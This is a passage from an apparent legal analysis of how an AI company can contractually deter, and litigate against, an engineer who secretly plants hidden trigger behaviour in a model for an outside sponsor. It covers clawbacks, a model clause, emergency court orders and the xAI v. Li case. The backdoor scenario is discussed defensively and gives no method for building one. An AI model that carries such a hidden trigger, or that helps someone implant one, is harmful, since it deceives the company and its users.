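Secrecy rules can themselves break federal labor law, which protects most employees when they discuss working conditions with each other. In March 2024 the National Labor Relations Board's lawyers accused SpaceX of tying severance pay to unlawful confidentiality and non-disparagement terms, as Morris (2024) reported in *Elon Musk made SpaceX workers sign illegal severance agreements, NLRB says*. An employment contract can avoid this problem by banning hidden changes to models without restricting what engineers say about the company.

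### Which law, which judge and who pays

An employer would prefer New York law to govern the contract because New York courts readily make disloyal employees forfeit pay. Without a choice-of-law clause, a court will usually apply the law of the state where the engineer works. If the contract has one, the court will generally follow it unless the chosen state has no real connection to the job, or that state's law conflicts with a basic policy of a state with a stronger interest.

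A New York statute lets parties with no connection to the state choose its law for contracts worth $250,000 or more, but it excludes contracts for personal services. A company that wants New York law to govern an employment contract therefore needs a real link to the state, such as a New York office where the engineer works. Section 925 of California's Labor Code bars employers from requiring someone who mainly lives and works in California, as a condition of employment, to give up the protection of California law or to litigate a California dispute elsewhere. The employee can have such a term set aside and recover legal fees. The rule doesn't apply if the employee's own lawyer negotiated the term, which would be practical for a few senior researchers but not for a thousand engineers.

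If a valid choice-of-law clause provides only that New York law governs "this agreement", a court may apply it to the contract claim but choose the law for the loyalty claim separately. Wording that covers any claim relating to the employment avoids this.

Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers. A contract can shift the cost to the loser, but under section 1717 of California's Civil Code a clause that favors only the employer becomes mutual, so an engineer who defeats the contract claim can recover fees from the company. New York courts will not read a general promise to cover losses as including fees in a suit between the two parties unless the wording is unmistakably clear. Fee clauses matter most in small cases. If retraining costs $60 million and the engineer has perhaps $10 million in all, another million in fees adds to a debt that the company will never collect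 in full. If a junior engineer has caused $200,000 of wasted computing, the company's ability to recover its fees may determine whether suing makes sense.

Arbitration sends a dispute to a private decision-maker, and a court can't impose it without an agreement. An AI company may value the privacy, since customers would learn from a public complaint that somebody had tampered with the model. Guild's arbitrator ordered the branch manager alone to pay over $10.6 million before the courts had decided anything about CrossCountry. But CrossCountry had no arbitration agreement with Guild, so Guild had to sue it separately. An employer that also wants to pursue the engineer's sponsor should expect two sets of proceedings.

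California judges also examine arbitration clauses for fairness. Since *Armendariz v. Foundation Health* (2000), a clause that employees must accept as a condition of work has to provide a neutral arbitrator, adequate exchange of evidence and a written decision, and the employer must bear the costs that only arbitration creates. The employer can't send the employee's claims to arbitration while keeping its own in court, so an exception that lets a party seek emergency court orders should be open to both sides. California and New York already let a party to an arbitration agreement ask a court for temporary relief, but only if the award might otherwise be worthless. With an express exception, the company would not have to argue that point when it first asks for an order.

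A clause on devices requires the engineer to return company equipment at once, keep relevant files and let the company inspect personal devices used for work. The default law already lets the company recover its own laptops, but without the engineer's consent, the company normally has to sue before it can search the engineer's phone, where messages from a sponsor are likely to be. Even with the clause, a company whose engineer refuses still has to go to a judge. Section 980 of California's Labor Code also restricts employers from demanding access to personal accounts, including email and text messages, but allows requests reasonably believed to be relevant to an investigation of misconduct. New York passed a similar law that took effect in 2024. A clause limited to specific devices and to an actual investigation is more likely to hold up in court than one that claims the right to look at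 anything at any time.

### Unvested stock, vested stock and clawbacks

The employer's position is strongest on stock, because it can withhold undelivered shares without going to court. The hypothetical engineer has $3 million in unvested stock, the same amount the sponsor paid. Once the company dismisses the engineer, vesting stops and the engineer loses that stock.

However, any engineer who resigns to join a rival loses the same $3 million, so the loss doesn't specifically punish tampering. An engineer who already plans to leave has accepted that loss. Vesting also continues until the company acts, which in this example costs it $125,000 for each month it investigates someone it isn't ready to fire. The contract can prevent this by suspending vesting during an investigation. The clause should have a time limit and require the company to deliver the withheld shares if the suspicion proves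 wrong, so that a manager can't use it against people who are merely unpopular.

SpaceX acquired the AI lab xAI in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and then sold its own shares to the public. SpaceX's *Form S-8 Registration Statement* (2026) includes the text of its 2024 stock plan. Under the plan, unless an individual award says otherwise, employees forfeit unvested stock units (promises of future shares) on the day they leave for any reason. Employees who leave in good standing normally have 60 days to use vested options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price), but those dismissed for cause lose even vested options immediately.

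That rule on dismissal for cause doesn't reach stock units that have already turned into shares. This matters a great deal at xAI, where the awards outstanding under its two plans when SpaceX made the filing covered almost 29 million shares in stock units and about 6 million in options. An xAI engineer paid mostly in units would lose little under a rule about options.

Under the SpaceX plan, the company can't impair an award it has already granted without the holder's written consent, unless its board decides that the change does no material harm. An employer with such a plan must therefore write a clawback clause into new grants or persuade employees to accept it for old ones, which they are unlikely to do once the company has accused them of something.

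SpaceX once claimed wider powers, according to documents that TechCrunch saw in 2024. The company could buy back vested shares within six months of an employee's departure, for $0 if it had fired the person for cause. It could also bar current and former staff from its twice-yearly buybacks for "an act of dishonesty against the company" or for breaking written policies. SpaceX was private at the time, and employees needed its permission to sell their shares, so a ban made the shares close to worthless while it lasted. Mary Russell, a lawyer who specializes in stock options, told TechCrunch that both the exclusion and the right to buy back shares from people who had done nothing wrong were unusual.

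A company loses some of that power when it goes public, because employees can sell their shares on the open market once any temporary restrictions end. Before its listing, SpaceX also moved a vesting date up from May to April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *SpaceX Moves Up Vesting Schedule for Employee Shares Before IPO*, 2026), which reduced the stock it could still withhold. Anthropic's shares were trading by November 20, 2026, when they closed at $88.91, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). An engineer at a listed lab can sell vested stock for cash within days, so a buyback right that covers only shares the engineer still holds is easy to avoid.

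The exhibits to Anthropic's stock-market filing include its equity plans and a term under which employees forfeit a new class of stock if they go to work for a competitor, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these Class E shares carry votes on a few limited matters and no economic rights. Losing them would cost the holder no money, so the term would do little to deter a saboteur.

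A clawback clause lets an employer recover stock that the employee already owns, or the proceeds of its sale. For the invented engineer, that means the $1.75 million that vested during the 14 months of deception. Delaware, where many technology companies incorporate, is now a good place to enforce such terms. In *LKQ v. Rutledge* (2024), its Supreme Court upheld an agreement that required a plant manager to give up stock, and repay the proceeds from any he had sold, after he joined a competitor. The court did not apply the reasonableness test it would have applied to a direct ban on competing. If Delaware enforces forfeiture against a manager who merely changed jobs, it should have little difficulty enforcing it against an engineer who sold access to a model. A Californian engineer would still invoke section 925 to avoid Delaware law.

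The clawbacks that US stock exchanges require of listed companies are no substitute for a contract clause. They apply only to executive officers' pay that was based on financial results the company later had to correct, so they don't cover engineers or misconduct such as planting a backdoor.

Employees owe income tax on stock units when the shares arrive, so an engineer who received $1.75 million in stock may have kept little more than half. A clause requiring repayment of the full sum would take more than the engineer kept. A clause limited to the after-tax amount recovers less, but a court is more likely to enforce it because it looks less like a punishment.

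### How OpenAI gave up the power to cancel vested stock

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, two leaders of OpenAI's safety research, left on the same day. Soon afterwards the news site Vox described the agreement OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. According to the passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the agreement barred them from ever criticizing OpenAI or admitting that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign stood to lose vested equity.

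OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered within days. As Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, he said the company had never used the provision and he had not known about it, but conceded that it should never have been in any company document. On May 23 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It released them from their promises not to criticize the company, unless the promise was mutual, and dropped that promise from its standard exit papers.

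This dispute wasn't about sabotage, but OpenAI's public statement, as quoted by Quartz, made no exception for misconduct: "we have not and never will take away vested equity". If OpenAI now tried to cancel the vested equity of an engineer who had subverted a model, the engineer's lawyer would cite that sentence first. OpenAI would reply that it was talking about people who had refused to sign exit papers. It isn't clear who would win.

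OpenAI can still sue such an engineer and, if it wins, have a court seize the equity to satisfy the judgment, but it can no longer cancel the equity first and leave the engineer to sue. That is a real loss when a lawsuit takes years. The episode also shows why employees distrust the power, since a company that can cancel vested stock for "dishonesty" can threaten a critic with the same clause. A lab that wants its staff to accept a clawback for tampering would do well to limit it to tampering and let a judge or arbitrator decide whether tampering happened.

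### A fixed sum payable on breach

A contract can set in advance the amount the engineer will owe for a breach, known as liquidated damages. Without such a clause, the employer must prove its loss. A fixed sum avoids arguments over how to count that loss, which is hardest to do when the loss is mostly a team's wasted time, as Tian's former colleagues describe.

Courts enforce a sum fixed in the contract for a breach if it estimates the loss, and refuse if it is a penalty meant to frighten. In New York, under *Truck Rent-A-Center v. Puritan Farms* (1977), the amount must bear a reasonable proportion to the probable loss, and the actual loss must be difficult to estimate precisely. In California, section 1671 of the Civil Code presumes that the sum is valid in most contracts outside consumer dealings, so the engineer has to show that it was unreasonable when the parties signed. English courts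 are more generous to the employer. Since *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), they have asked whether the sum is out of all proportion to any legitimate interest in having the promise kept. China's Labor Contract Law is stricter with employers and allows them to set such sums only for breach of a training commitment or a duty of confidentiality or non-competition, so an employer there could not simply set one for sabotage in a standard labor contract.

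If an AI company's contract fixes damages at $60 million for any breach of its rules on model changes, an engineer who forgot to log a trivial edit would owe the full amount. A judge would strike the clause down because it treats trivial and catastrophic breaches alike. The company would do better to fix damages for one serious breach and one kind of loss that it can't easily prove, such as the cost of finding a hidden change. If ten people who each cost $150,000 a month spend two months on the search, it costs $3 million, so a fixed sum of $1 million is easy to defend.

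The company should claim its other losses separately. A valid fixed sum normally replaces ordinary damages for the loss it covers, so an employer that set $1 million for the entire breach might be limited to that amount even if retraining the model cost $60 million. Retraining is also the easier loss to prove, because the company has the computing bills.

### What California and federal law forbid

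Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain people from working in a lawful trade, with narrow exceptions, so a company can't make an engineer promise to stay out of AI for two years after a breach, however bad the breach was. Since 2024 it has also been unlawful in California to try to enforce a non-compete. The section governs what people do after they leave, so an employer can still forbid disloyalty during the job. New York still enforces non-competes that are reasonable in length and scope.

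California's wage rules limit what an employer can take back on its own. Section 221 of the Labor Code bars it from collecting any part of the wages it has already paid an employee, and under section 219 a private agreement can't override that rule. An employer must also pay a dismissed employee's earned wages at once. If it willfully holds them back, it owes up to 30 days' further pay, which is about $35,000 at the invented engineer's salary. Even a company that is certain the engineer planted a backdoor has to hand over the last paycheck and then sue. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2025) recounts that the state's Supreme Court refused in 2019 to create another tort claim for unpaid wages, noting that workers already had "extensive remedies". Section 193 of New York's Labor Law also restricts deductions from wages.

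Stock is partly outside these rules. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the California Supreme Court held that an employee who resigned before his restricted shares vested had not earned them, so the employer did not withhold wages by keeping them. Vested shares are a harder question. A federal appeals court held in 1999 that stock options were not wages under section 221, and let IBM pursue a former employee for his option profits. But an engineer who receives five-sixths of their pay in stock units has a fair argument that the delivered shares are, in substance, wages.

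The newest limit is the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 692* (2025), which applies to contracts made on or after January 1, 2026. It bars "stay or pay" terms, which make a worker pay a debt, or impose "any penalty, fee, or cost", if the employment ends. The definition of a penalty expressly includes liquidated damages and lost profits, and a debt can consist of property as well as money. An employer that breaks the rule owes each worker $5,000 or their actual loss, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. A lab that put a forbidden term into 2,000 contracts would owe at least $10 million.

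AB 692 has no general exception for misconduct. It lets an employer reclaim a signing bonus if the worker chooses to leave or is dismissed for misconduct, but only under a separate agreement that the worker had at least five business days to show to a lawyer. The amount owed must shrink over a period of no more than two years and carry no interest, and the worker must have had the option of taking the bonus at the end of that period instead. This exception covers only payments made at the start of a job, so lawyers at Epstein Becker Green warn that the law may also affect retention bonuses for current staff.

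A drafter can respond by changing the event that triggers payment. A term in a new contract that requires the engineer to return stock "on dismissal for cause" depends on the end of employment, so it would be at serious risk under the statute. So would a right to buy back vested shares for $0 after dismissal. The statute's wording does not cover a term that requires the engineer to return stock because a court found deliberate tampering, whether or not the job has ended. No court is known to have approved this approach, and an engineer could fairly argue that the two triggers are the same in practice, because no company would keep employing a proven saboteur.

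Morgan Lewis' *California bans stay or pay employment clauses* (2025) called California's law the most comprehensive of its kind and noted that New York had a similar bill pending. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York bill that December. It covers promissory notes that fall due if a worker leaves before an agreed date, so it is even less relevant to a clause about sabotage than California's law.

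Federal law (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)) protects people from trade-secret liability for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime or other violation of law. Employers must give notice of this immunity in any contract that governs confidential information, though a reference to a policy that explains it is enough. If the notice is missing, the contract is still valid, but the employer can't recover extra damages for willful theft, or its legal fees, in a federal trade-secret suit against that employee. The contract must also allow the safety reports that SB 53 protects.

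### A model clause

The following wording assumes a Californian engineer and a company that pays largely in stock.

> 1. I will not change a model, its training data or its training code, or have a person or a program do so, unless I record the change in the company's log and describe truthfully what it does and why.
> 2. I will not accept anything of value from outside the company for influencing a model.
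> 3. If I break part 1 or 2, I will tell the security team within three days. If I do so before the company finds out, and help to reverse the change, I will owe nothing under parts 5 and 6.
> 4. If the company has good reason to suspect a deliberate breach, it may suspend the vesting of my stock for up to 90 days. If it does not establish one in that time, it will deliver the suspended stock at once.
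> 5. If a court or arbitrator finds that I deliberately broke part 1 or 2, I will return the stock that vested between the breach and its discovery, or its sale price, less the tax I paid. This applies even if my job has ended.
> 6. On the same finding, if the change put hidden behavior into a model that the company released, I will also pay $1 million toward the cost of finding it. The company may claim its other losses separately, including the cost of retraining.
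> 7. We will arbitrate our disputes, but either of us may ask a court for an emergency order.
> 8. These promises add to my duty of loyalty. They do not limit my right to report a danger or a suspected violation of law, or to discuss my working conditions. I have received the federal notice about reporting trade secrets in confidence.

Part 1 depends on concealment, so the company doesn't have to prove a motive. Its reference to programs covers an engineer who has a coding agent make the change. An engineer who makes a bad change but logs it honestly doesn't breach Part 1. Part 2 covers an engineer who has taken money to alter the model but hasn't yet done so.

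Under the leniency in part 3, the company gives up claims of up to $2.75 million against the invented engineer, made up of the $1.75 million of vested stock and the fixed $1 million. In return, the company may learn the trigger months earlier. An engineer who confesses is still liable for the ordinary losses.

Part 4 stops the company from paying $125,000 a month to someone it is investigating. Its 90-day limit will be too short for some cases, and the company will then have to decide whether to dismiss the employee on incomplete evidence. A longer limit would give managers more power over innocent employees and give judges more reason to call the term unfair.

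Part 5 requires a finding, which is the main safeguard for staff who remember the OpenAI episode. The requirement delays the company's recovery, because the engineer keeps the stock until somebody rules and may sell it and spend the proceeds before then. The last sentence of part 5 is there because of AB 692. Part 6 limits the fixed sum to one kind of harm and one kind of cost, for the same reasons that a $60 million figure fails.

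Part 7 binds both sides equally because a California judge would look for that first. It doesn't choose New York law, since the engineer could set that choice aside under section 925 unless their own lawyer had negotiated it. It also has no fee clause, because section 1717 would let whichever side won recover its fees, and the company has more to lose than an engineer who can't pay. Part 8 preserves the loyalty claim and gives the notice that federal law requires.

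## Getting emergency orders, and how long a civil case takes

Suppose the company's security team has just found the hidden behavior. The hypothetical engineer, who planted it 14 months earlier, still has a login and doesn't know that anyone has noticed. Most civil remedies take months or years, but a judge can issue an emergency order within days if the company presents good evidence. Whether the company has that evidence depends largely on what it does in the first week.

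### The first days after discovery

The company should copy the evidence before it confronts the engineer, because routine deletion destroys much of what would prove tampering. Access logs may last only 30 or 90 days, chat systems delete old messages, and teams delete checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) to free up storage. The company needs to stop these deletions and copy the engineer's work laptop and any instructions the engineer gave to a coding agent. It should also keep an untouched copy of the altered model, because repairing the model would otherwise destroy the main evidence.

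American courts expect both sides to preserve evidence once they foresee a lawsuit, and the penalty for failing to do so can decide the case. In *WeRide v. Huang*, a dispute over self-driving software, a federal judge in California granted WeRide a preliminary injunction in 2019. The next year he ruled against the main defendants without a trial because they had let their email system keep deleting messages and had wiped laptops. The lawyer Sarah Tishler, in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, cites the case as a warning that defendants have the most reason to destroy the engineering records that would prove the claim.

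Once it has its copies, the company should cut off the engineer's access at the same moment it confronts them. Suspension on full pay usually works better than firing the engineer at once. A suspended engineer is still an employee, so the company can direct them to return equipment and answer questions, and a refusal is a further breach. The engineer continues to receive salary, and their stock continues to vest unless the contract suspends vesting. At the interview, the company's lawyer has to make clear that she represents only the company. Otherwise the engineer may later claim that the conversation was confidential legal advice.

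A security team may prefer to watch in secret, hoping the engineer will lead it to the sponsor. That can work for a few days, but the backdoor stays live, and judges treat a long wait as evidence that there is no emergency. A company that keeps selling the altered model for three months and then asks for an urgent order will have to explain the delay.

The company must also decide when to call the FBI. Agents can get search warrants, and private litigants can't. But agents also take the phones and computers, so the company's experts can't examine them, and a criminal investigation gives the engineer a good reason to stop talking.

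Finally, the company needs to base its emergency motion on a legal claim it can support with documents in a few days. Breach of a written promise to record every change is the easiest to support, because proof of the engineer's purpose may have to wait for the bank records. If the contract requires arbitration, the company can still go to court for temporary relief.

### Temporary restraining orders and preliminary injunctions

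A temporary restraining order (TRO) holds matters in place for a few weeks. A preliminary injunction can do the same until trial. Federal judges use one test for both, which the Supreme Court set out in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The applicant must show that

1. it will probably win the case;
2. it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order;
3. the balance of hardship between the two sides favors the order; and
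4. the order is in the public interest.

The federal appeals courts that cover California and New York relax the first part when the hardship tips heavily toward the applicant, accepting "serious questions" about who will win. California's state courts weigh only the applicant's chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. English judges are more lenient on the merits. Under *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975), the claimant needs to show only a serious question to be tried, and the court then asks whether damages would be an adequate remedy.

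A tampering case could fail on the second part. Harm is irreparable if money can't make up for it later, and the company's biggest loss, the $60 million of retraining, is financial. The company therefore has to point to another harm, such as the sponsor using the trigger against customers, the engineer deleting the only messages that explain what the trigger does, or customers losing trust in the product.

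The harm must also be one that an order against the engineer would prevent. Once the company has revoked the engineer's login, a ban on entering its systems gives little extra protection, unless the engineer left another way in. A ban on contacting the sponsor or deleting files is much more useful. An order against the engineer can't stop the model from responding to its trigger, but the company can take its own model offline without a judge's permission.

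Many employment contracts state that any breach causes irreparable harm. Judges give such statements some weight but don't treat them as binding. Contracts may also say that the employer need not post a bond, which would compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure leaves the amount of the bond to the judge, who can set it at zero.

Under Rule 65, a judge can issue a TRO without hearing from the engineer only if sworn facts show that the harm would happen before the engineer could respond, and the company's lawyer must explain in writing why the engineer should get no notice. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge may extend it for another 14 for good cause. Any longer extension requires the engineer's consent. The engineer can ask the judge to lift the order on two days' notice. In California's state courts, the preliminary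 injunction hearing must normally follow within 15 days of the order, or 22 for good cause.

An injunction against the engineer also binds anyone who knows of the order and acts together with the engineer. A company that identifies a sponsor in the United States should therefore send the sponsor a copy immediately, though sending one to a foreign intelligence service would achieve very little.

Another drawback of suing is publicity. Court files are normally open, so a motion describing a backdoor reveals it to customers and may show attackers how to use it. The company can ask the judge to seal the technical details, but it can rarely keep the whole case secret.

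### Seizure without notice

The Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), a federal statute of 2016, goes further than a TRO. Under 18 U.S.C. 1836(b)(2), a judge can send federal officers to seize property without warning its owner, if that is necessary to stop a trade secret from spreading. Congress reserved this for "extraordinary circumstances". The applicant must show, among other things, that

- the person would evade or ignore an ordinary order;
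- the person actually has the secret and the property to be seized;
- the person would destroy or hide the material if warned; and
- the applicant has not publicized the request.

The court keeps what the officers take and holds a hearing within seven days. If the seizure was wrongful or excessive, the applicant has to pay for the damage.

Judges seldom grant these orders, and usually only after a milder one has failed. In *Mission Capital v. Romaka* (2016), a New York financial firm accused a broker of taking its client contacts. The judge first issued a temporary restraining order, and sent US marshals only after the broker avoided service and missed the hearing. English courts can grant a similar order, called a search order, under which an independent lawyer supervises a search of the defendant's premises.

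This procedure is well suited to a case against an engineer who took a copy of the weights home, but not to one against an engineer who altered them in place, because the company already has the altered model. The company might want the engineer's private notes on the trigger, and could argue that it owns them because anything an employee makes through the job belongs to the employer. But information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, and it is hard to see how a company could have done that for a trigger it didn't know about.

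### xAI v. Li

The best recent example of emergency relief against an AI engineer involves copied files rather than an altered model. Xuechen Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and worked on training Grok. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), the company arranged for him to sell $4.7 million of his shares in June 2025 and another $2.2 million in July. xAI alleges that on July 25, the day he received the second payment, he renamed and compressed confidential files, copied them from his work laptop to personal storage, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned on July 28 to go to OpenAI, where he was due to start on August 19. On his last day at xAI, August 1, he signed a certificate that he had returned everything.

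xAI found the copying on August 11, in a routine review of its security logs, and emailed Li a demand for the files that day. Li changed the password to the account that held them, also that day. He then met xAI's lawyers on August 14 and 15 with his own criminal lawyer beside him and, xAI alleges, admitted in a handwritten statement that he had taken the files and covered his tracks. On August 18 he signed an agreement that let experts search his devices and accounts. The credentials he supplied didn't open the account that mattered, and his lawyer told xAI that he couldn't remember the password he had set a week before. xAI sued on August 28.

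This is xAI's account, and no court has tried the claims. Still, the sequence suggests that sending a demand letter before suing hurt xAI in some ways. The letter gave Li a reason to change the password, and xAI says it delayed seeking emergency relief because he seemed to be cooperating. xAI did get a written confession, which few plaintiffs have so early.

xAI made two claims for breach of contract, one under the DTSA, one under California's computer-tampering law, and one for fraud, based on the false certificate. An AI company could copy that last idea by having engineers certify each year that they have made no unrecorded changes. xAI did not claim breach of the duty of loyalty. California's own trade-secret statute may explain why, since it displaces most other claims that rest on the same taking of information, apart from those in contract.

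The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) came on September 2, five days after the complaint. Judge Rita Lin adapted it from xAI's draft. Li had three business days to give up control of his personal devices and online accounts for up to 14 days, so that experts could find and delete xAI's material. He also had to list every place where he had ever kept it, hand over his passwords, and help xAI reset any he had forgotten. The order forbade him to use xAI's information or delete anything relevant. It gave him seven days to answer written questions under oath and ten days to sit for a deposition.

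The order also barred Li from any generative-AI role at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing generative AI with anyone who worked there, until xAI confirmed that its information was gone. Those limits cover most of an AI researcher's working life. The DTSA forbids injunctions that keep people out of a job merely because of what they know, or that conflict with state laws protecting the right to work, of which California's is the strongest. The ban is defensible because it depended on files rather than on Li's knowledge. But it let xAI decide when the deletion was confirmed, and xAI had no reason to hurry.

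The judge's changes to the draft mostly protected Li. He could buy new devices and open new accounts, as long as he moved nothing to them from the old ones, and the order covered only devices and accounts he had created or used since joining xAI. He could also withhold conversations with his lawyers.

The order is a weak precedent. It states that the evidence met the test for a TRO and refers to reasons the judge gave aloud at the hearing. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that Li's lawyer conceded early in that hearing that an order would issue. Nobody argued irreparable harm in depth.

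The TRO could run for 35 days, until October 7, because both sides had agreed to the longer period. The court later moved the preliminary injunction hearing to December 2, 2025. No trial verdict or settlement has been widely reported, so more than a year after it was issued, the emergency order is still the main thing xAI has won.

### The right to silence in a civil case

The day before xAI sued, FBI agents searched Li and his home, car and hotel room. According to his court filings, which Beck Reed Riden summarizes, they took three phones, several computers and a flash drive, and told him he was the subject of a criminal investigation. Part of the civil order therefore required him to surrender devices the government already had.

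The Fifth Amendment lets a person refuse, in both civil and criminal cases, to give testimony that could help convict them. It doesn't normally protect documents that already exist. But handing something over can itself count as testimony, because the person is admitting that it exists and that they have it. Li's lawyers argued that listing his accounts and producing the files would give prosecutors evidence they were missing.

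The bans on using the files, deleting evidence or working for a competitor did not appear to the judge to raise a Fifth Amendment issue, since obeying them requires no statement. For the surrender of devices and the sworn answers, she gave Li one day to say what he refused to do and both sides until September 8 to file arguments. Her order of September 9 required him to attend a deposition and respond to xAI's requests, but let him claim his Fifth Amendment privilege question by question. She also allowed xAI to start demanding evidence from other people and companies immediately.

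Since *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976), a civil court may infer from a person's refusal to answer a question that the honest answer would have hurt them, whereas a jury may not hold silence against a criminal defendant. Federal courts in California first require some independent evidence of the fact in question, so an employer can't build its whole case on a refusal.

The inference from silence helps an employer win money, but it doesn't reveal the trigger hidden in the model. The only person who knows the trigger can lawfully refuse to disclose it while a prosecution is possible. English law is more favorable to the claimant. Section 72 of the Senior Courts Act 1981 removes the privilege against self-incrimination in civil cases about intellectual property or commercial information, and in exchange prosecutors can't use the answers to prove related offenses.

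A company should therefore try to get the engineer's own account in the first days, while the engineer is still employed and has something to gain from cooperating. xAI got a handwritten statement about two weeks before the FBI's searches became an issue in court.

### xAI v. OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had lured away staff to get xAI's secrets. The suit is a useful guide to what an employer must know before it sues the organization behind an engineer.

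Judge Lin dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI on February 24, 2026, with permission to try again. xAI had described eight people who left for OpenAI at about the same time, two of whom had allegedly taken source code, but it alleged no wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reported. According to heise online's *No plausible claim*, the judge accepted that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees", but OpenAI was the only defendant.

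xAI then asked for six months to investigate. The judge refused in March, and according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) she thought xAI should have investigated before it sued. The next version of the complaint concentrated on Li, including a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. On June 15 she dismissed that too, this time for good. She held that xAI had not shown that Li disclosed secrets in the presentation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026), or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have disclosed any, as the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) adds. Asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

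xAI's early victory against Li had counted against it. OpenAI withdrew its offer and Li never started work there, so there was no basis for inferring that OpenAI had used anything he took. Tishler suggests that plaintiffs keep this in mind when they decide which order to seek first.

She is right about the tension, but an employer with a tampered model should probably ignore it. Few companies would leave a backdoor open in the hope that the sponsor would use it and incriminate itself. A sponsor who paid $3 million has also left a trail of a kind that xAI never alleged against OpenAI. A company that suspects a rival or a foreign buyer, but has no evidence beyond the engineer's phone records, should sue the engineer first and use that case to demand bank and message records from others. If it sues the sponsor too soon, it may lose the claim for good.

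### Does confidentiality law cover putting something in?

Li allegedly took information out of the company, but trade secret law may not cover a saboteur who secretly alters a model. Employers will want it to, since lawyers describe trade secret suits as a favored way for AI companies to take action against former staff, according to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*.

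Under the DTSA, misappropriation means acquiring a trade secret improperly, disclosing it, or using it without consent. The hypothetical engineer acquired the company's secrets in the ordinary course of the job. If the engineer told the sponsor how the data filters work, that is disclosure, and the claim is simple. Otherwise, the claim depends on whether the engineer's conduct counts as "use".

The employer has a respectable argument that the engineer misused a trade secret. The statute covers use by someone who learned the secret under a duty to keep it or to *limit its use*, which describes an employee. The Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition treats as use any exploitation of a secret that is likely to injure its owner or enrich the user, and here the engineer did both. xAI's complaint claims trade-secret protection for model weights, training data and tuning methods, among other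 things. If the weights are a secret, someone who runs extra training on them to implant a trigger has plainly used them without the company's consent.

The engineer's lawyer will answer that the statute protects the value information has because others don't know it. After the tampering, the weights and filters are as secret as before, though the company no longer has a sound model. If every unapproved act involving confidential material were misappropriation, an employee who ran a private experiment on the company's model over a weekend would have broken a federal statute that has a criminal counterpart. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court refused to read the federal computer-crime law in a way that had that kind of result.

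California case law could help either side. In *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel* (2010), the Court of Appeal held that a customer who ran software built from stolen source code had not used the code, and compared the customer to somebody who eats a pie without ever seeing the recipe. By that reasoning, an engineer who wrote examples to get past the company's filters did use its secrets, so the DTSA claim looks plausible. The claim looks weak against an engineer who only put corrupted files in a shared folder, and hopeless against one who shut down a colleague's training runs.

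Tishler's main concern in xAI's dispute with OpenAI was that nobody can tell from outside whether stolen material shaped a rival's model. A company whose own model has been altered would find proof easier in this respect, because it holds the weights, logs and old checkpoints and can examine them. It may still be unable to show which training examples produced the behavior, because the people who build these systems don't fully understand how they work.

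Without a federal claim, a Californian company suing a Californian engineer usually has to go to state court and can't ask for a seizure. But if the company calls the tampering a trade-secret case under state law, the engineer can argue that California's trade-secret statute displaces the loyalty claim. A careful lawyer would plead the taking of information separately from the alteration of the model.

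Confidentiality agreements may cover more conduct than the statute. The one Li signed forbids employees to use confidential information unless their work requires it or an officer approves, and inserting a backdoor is not part of any employee's work. The employer would still have to convince a court that the parties meant a secrecy agreement to cover sabotage.

The laws on computer damage describe the conduct better. Section 502 of California's Penal Code covers adding data without permission as well as altering it. xAI relied on the part of that section that deals with copying. A victim can sue under either part for compensation, an injunction and legal fees. One provision of the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act concerns damage without authorization rather than access, so *Van Buren* is less of an obstacle. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld a conviction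 under that provision of a computer administrator who had full access to his employer's systems and deleted files before quitting. The Act also allows some civil suits, which may be the employer's best route into federal court. The engineer would argue that changing a model's behavior leaves the computer running perfectly.

### Why a court usually can't freeze the engineer's savings

By the time xAI discovered the copying, Li had held about $7 million in cash for more than two weeks. xAI requested emergency orders covering his phones, storage accounts and next job, but not his bank accounts, which a federal judge probably couldn't have frozen to secure a damages award.

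The reason is *Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999). Investors who had sued a Mexican toll-road builder over unpaid notes feared that it would give its remaining assets to other creditors before they could win, and a district judge ordered it not to. The Supreme Court reversed 5–4, holding that federal courts have no power to freeze a defendant's assets for a plaintiff who claims only money and doesn't yet have a judgment. The majority reasoned that federal courts have the powers that English courts of equity had in 1789, and that this was not one of them. Justice Ginsburg, in dissent, thought that equity should adapt to a world in which debtors can send money abroad almost instantly.

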